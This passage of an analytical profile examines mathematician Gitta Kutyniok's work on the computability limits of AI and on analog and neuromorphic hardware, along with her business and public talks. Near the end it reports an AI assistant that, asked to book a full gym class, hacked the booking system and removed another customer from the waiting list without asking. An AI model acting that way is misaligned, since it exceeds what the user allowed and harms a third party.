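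The theorem holds for any digital method, not just AI. It covers the sparse regularization that Kutyniok's early work helped to develop, so it would still apply if a hospital replaced a neural network with a classical algorithm. It also has no established link to the traffic sign with stickers. Boche and colleagues write that the barrier "may not be connected to today's instabilities". *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), also by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, is closer to that example. They prove that for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. Because the obstacle there is the training method, a change of hardware would not obviously remove it.

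A more practical objection is that the theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all matrices A of a given size, whereas each scanner has its own A. Boche and colleagues accept that a solver for one fixed inverse problem may still be possible. In the illustration, a machine given a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1 needs only a few digits to return (0.5, 0) with certainty. They reply that a user would want the computer to recognise which inputs are safe, and that earlier results rule out a general system for warning about unsafe ones.

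The theorem is also about the distance to the minimizer, not to the true image. If the scan shows only that x₁ + x₂ = 1, the true object could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or something else, and no computer can determine which from the scan alone. Even finding the exact minimizer would not ensure a correct diagnosis.

Kutyniok conceded in Belgrade that non-computable problems can be solved in practice "if limited precision succeeds", though without a guarantee of correctness. Her group has since strengthened this concession in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025). The paper extends the negative results by showing that many classification problems on real numbers are not computable, that no general learning algorithm can exactly recover every network from data, and that no algorithm can predict when an approximation to a non-computable problem will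 fail. It also shows that quantization, which replaces real numbers with a discrete set of values, removes or partly overcomes these problems. If a₁ and a₂ are whole multiples of one millionth, a digital computer can compare them exactly and solve the problem in the illustration without error.

Quantization is limited because no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem. But it makes a guarantee possible on ordinary hardware for problems that are discrete to begin with. In the 2024 preprint, Boche and colleagues wrote that hardware beyond purely digital computation "might be a solution". The same paragraph in the journal version omits that sentence.

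### A machine that calculates exactly

The case for new hardware comes from a companion paper of April 2022, *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, by Boche, Fono and Kutyniok. The paper replaces the Turing machine with the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer that Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale proposed in 1989. This machine stores real numbers exactly, and adds, multiplies and compares them in single steps. It would solve the problem in the illustration by testing whether a₁ is greater than a₂.

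For real-valued problems, they prove that for each size m × N there is one such machine that returns an exact solution of basis pursuit for every A, y and ε > 0 for which a solution exists. The same holds for a version of the lasso with a squared error term, λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂², for every λ > 0. The proof rewrites each task as minimizing a polynomial over a region described by polynomial inequalities, which an algorithm going back to Alfred Tarski can do in finitely many steps. That algorithm is too slow for many applications, and the proof uses it only to show that a solver exists.

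Magnetic resonance imaging involves complex numbers, whose absolute values require square roots that a Blum–Shub–Smale machine cannot compute exactly. Boche and colleagues therefore change the problem, either by adding up the sizes of the real and imaginary parts separately or by approximating ‖x‖₁ with a polynomial. They have no bound on how far the solutions of the polynomial version lie from the original ones. The limitation on square roots also prevents them from directly treating the square-root lasso in the digital theorem.

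The two theorems also use different definitions of "computable". A Turing machine only has to approximate √2 to any desired accuracy, which it can do, whereas a Blum–Shub–Smale machine has to produce √2 exactly, so neither machine is simply the stronger one.

On her Belgrade slides, Kutyniok summarised the companion result as showing that a deep neural network can compute the solution on an analog machine. However, the proof uses Tarski's procedure to compute the solution, not a neural network. A single ReLU network with inputs a₁ and a₂ could not replace that procedure, because it computes a continuous function on any hardware and so cannot jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

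The argument's main weakness is that it assumes exact input. The groups around Hansen proved that the barrier returns for Blum–Shub–Smale machines if the input is approximate. Boche and colleagues reply that this ignores the machine's main strength, exact processing. The reply is fair for the mathematical model, but a scanner's measurements contain errors. If a₁ and a₂ are known only to within a millionth, exact arithmetic does not help determine which is larger.

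### From the ideal machine to real chips

In 2023 Kutyniok linked reliable AI to quantum computing in her talks. On 21 April, at a conference in honour of the mathematician Stéphane Mallat, she promised "a surprising connection to novel computing approaches such as quantum computing". Five days later she gave *The Modern Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "From Reliable AI to Quantum Computing". But in a survey from the same year, *Reliable AI: Does the Next Generation Require Quantum Computing?*, Kutyniok, Boche and Aras Bacho conclude that some of the digital limits persist on the standard models of quantum computing. This is expected because a Turing machine can simulate those models, though much more slowly, so quantum computers may save time but cannot compute a non-computable function.

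Kutyniok did not drop quantum computing entirely. The Belgrade slides list it as a possible future development, alongside biocomputing (computing with living cells) and neuromorphic computing. In *Gitta Kutyniok*, a profile on the website of the Munich quantum research cluster MCQST, she counts it among "innovative analog computing approaches". Some quantum simulators are analog, but the survey's positive results concern the Blum–Shub–Smale machine.

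Neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on nerve cells, then became her main candidate. In the abstract for the third of her Distinguished Lectures at UCLA, *Overcoming the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence*, Kutyniok moves from the limits of Turing machines to Blum–Shub–Smale machines, and then to the "tremendous importance" of neuromorphic hardware. The second step is unproven. Boche and colleagues mention a conjecture that the Blum–Shub–Smale machine describes neuromorphic systems, but they state that no such device exists, that nobody knows whether one can be built, and that the effects of noise still need study. They call the model unsuitable for judging current analog hardware.

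Real analog chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, which fluctuate. A chip that cannot distinguish 1.000 from 1.001 runs into the ambiguity in the illustration long before a digital computer, which can carry more digits. Some neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi research chips, are digital, so the original theorem applies to them in full.

The networks designed for such chips do not close the gap either. In a spiking neural network, a neuron sends out a pulse when the total of its incoming pulses passes a threshold, and the timing of the pulses carries the information. In Belgrade, Kutyniok presented her result with Manjot Singh and Fono that ordinary ReLU networks can emulate spiking ones, which do "strictly better concerning complexity" only "in certain cases". By this result, spiking networks may need fewer neurons for some tasks but do not extend what networks can compute.

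Kutyniok also connects computability with the law, and her Belgrade slides list algorithmic transparency among the legal requirements that next-generation computing should fulfil. In a 2024 paper, she, Boche and Fono treat a computation as transparent if one can retrace the factors that influence it, and argue that Blum–Shub–Smale machines could achieve this for inverse problems more generally than Turing machines. This standard is more demanding than the AI Act's, which calls for an explanation of a decision's main elements. Such an explanation does not depend on calculating a minimizer to arbitrary accuracy.

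### The energy argument

Energy had been a secondary argument from the start. The companion paper mentions "tremendous" expected savings from neuromorphic hardware, and energy efficiency is the fourth item in the vision on the Belgrade slides. The same slide gives the web address of EcoLogic Computing, which Kutyniok co-founded. Her stake in the company is relevant to her recommendations of new hardware, though it does not affect the proofs.

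In 2025 Kutyniok's lecture titles began to refer to energy use, through the word "sustainable". In January she spoke at the DLD conference in Munich about redesigning hardware for energy efficiency and introduced GAIn, a project on energy-efficient and trustworthy AI with colleagues in Munich and Dresden, according to MCML's *Gitta Kutyniok Speaks at DLD Conference 2025* (2025). In February she gave a plenary lecture in Paris on "Trustworthy and Sustainable AI". She gave a similar lecture, *Reliable and Sustainable AI* (Kutyniok, 2025), in Stockholm and Pisa in October, Cambridge in December and Tbilisi in January 2026. In its abstract, she names two major limitations of today's AI, "a lack of reliability and excessive energy consumption", and proposes neuromorphic computing as an answer to both.

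The energy argument is easier to defend because it needs no exact real numbers. A chip that performs the same task with less electricity is useful even if it is noisy, and engineers can measure the saving. But in analog circuits limited by thermal noise, each additional bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy needed, so analog chips save the most energy when they calculate coarsely, whereas the Blum–Shub–Smale theorem requires unlimited precision. A chip could therefore save energy without coming any closer to the guarantee.

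### Interpretability in 2026

On 3 September 2026 Kutyniok applied the hardware argument to explanations in her talk *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability* (Kutyniok, 2026). In the abstract, she notes that a visually convincing explanation may reveal little about the model, and asks which properties an explanation should have and whether anyone can compute or verify them. The first part of the talk covers a method with proven guarantees, including consistency with the original data. The second covers computational limits and the difference between analog and digital models. She concludes that a meaningful notion of interpretability must account for the hardware.

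The hardware matters less than this suggests for the explanations in her earlier keynotes. A digital photograph has finitely many pixels and colour values, and a network stored on a digital computer has weights with finitely many digits. A Turing machine could therefore in principle find the smallest set of pixels for a rate-distortion explanation. The obstacle is the time the search takes, which the results on Blum–Shub–Smale machines do not reduce. Non-computability could matter for explanations of idealised continuous images, the setting in which her group proved that ShearletX creates no false edges.

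## Talks to business and the general public

Kutyniok was explaining the reliability problem to the public before she had the computability theorem. She gave the first of LMU's AI Lectures, a series of virtual evening talks open to everyone, on 19 October 2021 (date from MCML's *Insights Into Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

### A forecast from 2021

According to LMU (2021), Kutyniok credited the success of AI to enormous computing power, large datasets and deep neural networks, but said that training was "largely based on trial and error". Researchers had no in-depth theory of how a network reaches its decisions, and small changes to the setup could cause errors that nobody could explain. She considered both problems crucial for autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Earlier that year, in Thurau's *Understanding How Machines Learn*, she had called the effectiveness of deep learning a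 mystery and said that "we have no error estimate" for neural networks.

Even so, she expected decisive breakthroughs in the coming years, particularly in AI's reliability, explainability and mathematical foundations, because more and more scientists were working on these questions.

Five years later, the forecast looks too optimistic. Mathematicians have proved many more theorems, including those on graph networks and shearlet explanations, but none guarantees the behaviour of the large models people now use every day. In a 2022 magazine editorial, *Zuverlässige Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Reliable Artificial Intelligence"), Kutyniok wrote that certificates for AI were still at a very early stage. In her abstract for a 2026 conference at the University of Southern Denmark, on SDU's *Speakers* page, she still lists a lack of reliability as one of the two major limitations of AI. In September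 2026, Celine Spannagl of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation said in 1E9's *KI außer Kontrolle?* that current models remain a black box in many respects, even to researchers.

Kutyniok set no date and no test for a "decisive" breakthrough, so nobody can check the forecast exactly. Her group's most far-reaching result, posted four months after the lecture, was the theorem on what digital computers cannot do. The trial and error she complained about has since produced far more capable systems without a theory.

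### A neuron, a cat and Oktoberfest

On 23 September 2025, Kutyniok gave companies an online introduction to AI in a webinar series run by the Bavarian chambers of industry and commerce. Her slides, *Einführung in KI* (Kutyniok, 2025), cover what AI is, where companies can use it, what it may offer in future, what its problems and limits are, and where it is heading.

In the first part she defines AI as systems that take on tasks which otherwise need human intelligence, such as understanding texts, finding information and supporting decisions. She traces neural networks back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described an artificial neuron modelled on the brain. Her example has three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, with weights 1, 4 and 2, and a threshold of 10:

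2·1 + 1·4 + 3·2 = 12

Since 12 is above 10, the neuron fires and returns 1. If the second input, which has the largest weight, fell from 1 to 0, the total would drop to 8 and the neuron would return 0. On the next slide, Kutyniok introduces the ReLU function from her congress survey. With ReLU, the same neuron would return 12 − 10 = 2.

She compares training to the way a child who has seen many cats and dogs can classify a new one. A network receives the pixels of labelled photographs and adjusts its weights and thresholds until it returns 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Testing it on photographs held back from training then shows whether it can classify new images.

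This is a fair summary, but one sentence on the slides wrongly claims that the better a model trains, the better its results on new data. That overlooks overfitting. Large networks usually avoid it, for reasons that her congress survey lists as an open problem. Her chair's *News overview* introduces a paper with the same question of why networks that can memorise all their training data still generalize.

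For language models, Kutyniok explains that the network predicts the most probable next word. After "Bavaria is the", for instance, it might continue with "state" or with "most beautiful". To do this it represents words as lists of numbers, with which it can calculate:

Bavarian Oktoberfest = carnival − Brazil + Germany

In a made-up example, each word has three numbers, which measure festivity, closeness to Brazil and closeness to Germany. Carnival is at (9, 8, 1), Brazil at (1, 8, 0) and Germany at (1, 0, 8). Carnival minus Brazil plus Germany is then (9, 0, 9), and if Oktoberfest is at (9, 0, 8), it is probably the nearest word. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per word, most with no such simple meaning, and the result usually lands near a word rather than exactly on it.

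Kutyniok then presents reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, as another method alongside neural networks. In practice the two overlap, because developers use reinforcement learning to train neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. The phrase "predicts the next word" therefore describes how such a model produces text but leaves out much of how it learned what to write.

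### Helpers for every situation

The second part covers applications. For small companies and start-ups, Kutyniok suggests chatbots that answer routine questions around the clock and arrange appointments, tools that turn a few keywords into a website or newsletter, and software that finds patterns in sales, stock levels and customer feedback. Farmers can use drones, sensors that replace laboratory analyses, and automatic suggestions for mixing fertiliser. In medicine, AI can reconstruct images from fewer measurements, which lowers the radiation dose. The talk includes nothing else from the tomography material in her congress lecture.

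Kutyniok names an advantage for each application but gives no figures for savings, error rates or costs. A company could use the list to decide which applications to try, but would need more information before buying one.

In the short third part, Kutyniok promises "super-intelligent" AI helpers for every situation, both software and robots. She expects them to significantly amplify people's mental abilities and, in the case of robots, their physical abilities too. The slides include no date or argument for this. The promise is odd given her usual complaint that nobody can guarantee what today's much weaker systems will do. She also does not explain how users would check advice from a helper more intelligent than they are.

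### Reliability without theorems

The fourth part contains the longest list of problems, covering reliability, energy consumption, misuse, and three difficulties specific to Germany. Under reliability, Kutyniok names poor robustness and hallucinations, insufficient error bounds, unfair decisions caused by bad training data, and missing explanations. She describes poor robustness and hallucinations together as small changes with large, unpredictable effects. That description fits the traffic sign with stickers, for which she cites the 2018 study, but it fits hallucinations less well because a chatbot can invent a court case or a product feature in answer to an ordinary question.

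She uses pictures to show how the lack of explanations for AI decisions can be addressed. In one, a network has classified an image as "honeycomb", and her group's rate-distortion explanation marks the parts that mattered. The others show images classified as "horse" and include a reference to a 2019 study by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues.

The study shows why a correct answer isn't enough. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the training data had a line of text naming the source, and a classifier had learned to identify horses by that text. When the researchers removed the text from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The slide attributes the horse decisions to a neural network, but the classifier in this well-known example used an older technique, and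 the neural network in the same study relied on the horse itself.

1E9 describes the same kind of mistake in skin-cancer systems, which took a ruler or pen mark beside a harmless mole as a sign of melanoma because many of the melanoma photographs in their training data contained one. The horse is probably a better example for a business audience than the "diaper" and the "screw" in the research keynotes, because the researchers confirmed the explanation by changing the picture.

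### Twenty watts

Kutyniok compares the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with AI, which needs several hundred. She concludes that AI must use drastically less energy.

The figures are roughly right for one brain and one chip, since a widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, draws up to 700 watts. But watts measure the rate of energy use, so the energy a task needs also depends on how long it takes. A person who spends an hour writing a page uses about 20 watt-hours of brain power. Eight H100 chips running at full power for ten seconds use about 16 watt-hours and can serve many users at once. A higher wattage therefore does not by itself make AI the less efficient writer, although this comparison leaves out the training of the model, the cooling of the data centre and the rest of the writer's body.

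Her second piece of evidence is a chart from a 2021 plan by the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an American industry consortium. The chart predates ChatGPT and compares world energy production with the energy needed for communication rather than AI. According to a press summary on the chair's news page, a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. That was a common estimate, but it was already out of date at the time of the webinar. In August 2025 Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text query to its Gemini assistant, slightly less than the 0.3 watt-hours it had given for a search in 2009. Long tasks use far more energy than a short query, and total consumption can rise even as each answer uses less, so the case for efficient hardware does not depend on the tenfold figure.

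Kutyniok proposes software remedies (compression, quantization and better training) and hardware remedies (neuromorphic chips, quantum computers and other new chips). A company can use the software remedies now by choosing a smaller or compressed model, but it has little influence over the hardware ones.

### Law as remedy and obstacle

On the misuse of AI, Kutyniok discusses fraudsters who trick people into revealing sensitive information, and fake news, which generative AI lets anyone produce and spread quickly. As remedies, she offers the EU's AI Act, with its "right to an explanation" and "algorithmic transparency", and Bavaria's alliance against disinformation, which involves the state's ministries for digital affairs and the interior.

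The right to an explanation is poorly suited to these problems. It may help a rejected job applicant, but it does little for a victim of fraud, who already knows what the fraudster wanted. The Act's rules on labelling deepfakes are more relevant, although criminals will ignore them. The slides also omit a duty that applied to the audience. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies that use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough, but Kutyniok presents learning to use AI only as good advice.

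A few slides later, "restrictive laws" appear among Germany's problems, together with a shortage of IT specialists and public scepticism. Her evidence for all three comes from news reports that were two to three years old at the time:

- An average of 67,924 IT jobs were vacant in 2022, the most since the count began in 2010.
- More than half of Germans were afraid of AI in April 2023, and few trusted the state to deal with it.
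- In September 2022, more companies than a year earlier reported that data protection had stopped at least one innovation project.

The first figure no longer described the labour market. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, counts vacancies differently and gets higher numbers, but its total fell from 149,000 in 2023 to 109,000 in 2025. The second figure comes from the months after ChatGPT's release, when few Germans had much experience with such tools. The third is based on what companies said had stopped their projects, which may not always have been the real reason.

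Kutyniok treats law as both a remedy and an obstacle. These views are compatible, since the remedy is the AI Act and the obstacle in her example is data protection law, and one law can protect people while another burdens companies too much. But she does not say which rules she would relax, and the same data protection law limits what companies may do with the health data whose misuse she worries about in the Belgrade keynote. In March 2025 she took part in a discussion announced with the question of whether Europe had put itself in chains too early with the AI Act. The chair's summary includes the question but not her answer.

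Kutyniok wants Germany to have more specialists who understand reliability, and points to the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI, a graduate school she directs with Stephan Günnemann. She also promotes a "House of AI" in Munich, a building and virtual campus where companies, researchers and public bodies would work together.

### Assist, not decide alone

The final part places AI in a fourth industrial revolution, after steam power, the assembly line and the computer. Kutyniok has kept to this theme. The chair's website lists a January 2026 interview titled *Wir stehen am Beginn einer neuen industriellen Revolution* ("We are at the beginning of a new industrial revolution").

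Her closing advice is more modest. She warns that AI can hallucinate, and she says that companies must protect sensitive data and people should learn to use the tools. She also says that AI "assists" and does not decide alone, and that it should support workers without replacing them. Some of her examples conflict with this. She counts "saving sales staff" among the advantages of recommendation systems, and the slides on farming include automatic decision-making.

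The advice is sensible for a tool that makes suggestions, but it works only if the person can spot a bad one. An employee who approves two hundred automatic recommendations a day will probably read few of them closely. The advice is also harder to follow with agents, which act on a user's behalf. 1E9 reports that an AI assistant, asked by an Australian to book a place in a full gym class, hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list without asking. Kutyniok's slides don't discuss which actions should need a person's approval.

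### What each audience hears

| Subject | Research lectures | 2025 webinar |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gradient descent and error bounds | Cats and dogs |
| Explanations | Definition of RDE and proof of its difficulty | Honeycomb and horse pictures |
| Case for new hardware | Computability and energy | Energy |
| AI Act | Requirements to express in mathematics | Remedy for misuse |

The most important omission is the non-computability theorem. The fourth part of the webinar is billed as covering the "limits" of AI, but its slides list only practical limits that better technology, training or policy might remove. Kutyniok therefore recommends neuromorphic hardware to the companies without the argument she presents to researchers as its mathematical basis. The companies lose little, because the energy argument is the stronger of the two for real chips. In the abstract for SDU, by contrast,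 she gives researchers both arguments and suggests that spiking networks may lead to systems that are "provably reliable".

The type of audience does not fully explain the omission, because Kutyniok has raised the question with people in business before. On an industrial AI podcast in July 2023, she asked whether truly reliable deep learning models could exist on given hardware.

The webinar also omits certificates, although Kutyniok wrote in the 2022 editorial that several of their components were already clearly needed. Certificates would clearly be useful to a company choosing between AI products. The webinar mentions "insufficient error bounds" but doesn't suggest any questions a buyer could ask a supplier, such as how often the system failed on data like the company's own.

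### A task for society

The charity lecture announced for 23 July 2026 at the Seidlvilla, a cultural centre in Munich, had a different emphasis. Rausgegangen's announcement, *Künstliche Intelligenz als gesellschaftliche Aufgabe* ("Artificial intelligence as a task for society"), describes an introduction to the opportunities and limits of AI, with a focus on responsibility, transparency and social participation, followed by a discussion. Tickets cost 18 euros, or 15 at the reduced rate, in aid of the intercultural foundation Kolibri. Responsibility and transparency also feature in the keynotes. Error bounds cannot settle who has a say in how society uses AI, and the webinar hardly touches on this question of participation.

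The webinar slides, LMU's account of the 2021 lecture and the announcement for 2026 do not mention a loss of human control over AI or a catastrophe caused by AI. The Belgrade keynote's example of a safety problem is an accident with a robot. But Kutyniok has taken part in wider debates. In April 2023, weeks after an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, she answered viewers' questions about the opportunities and risks of AI on German public television with Tiemo Wölken, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament. LMU's list of her media appearances for that month includes a *Tagesspiegel* article on whether an AI could conquer the world.
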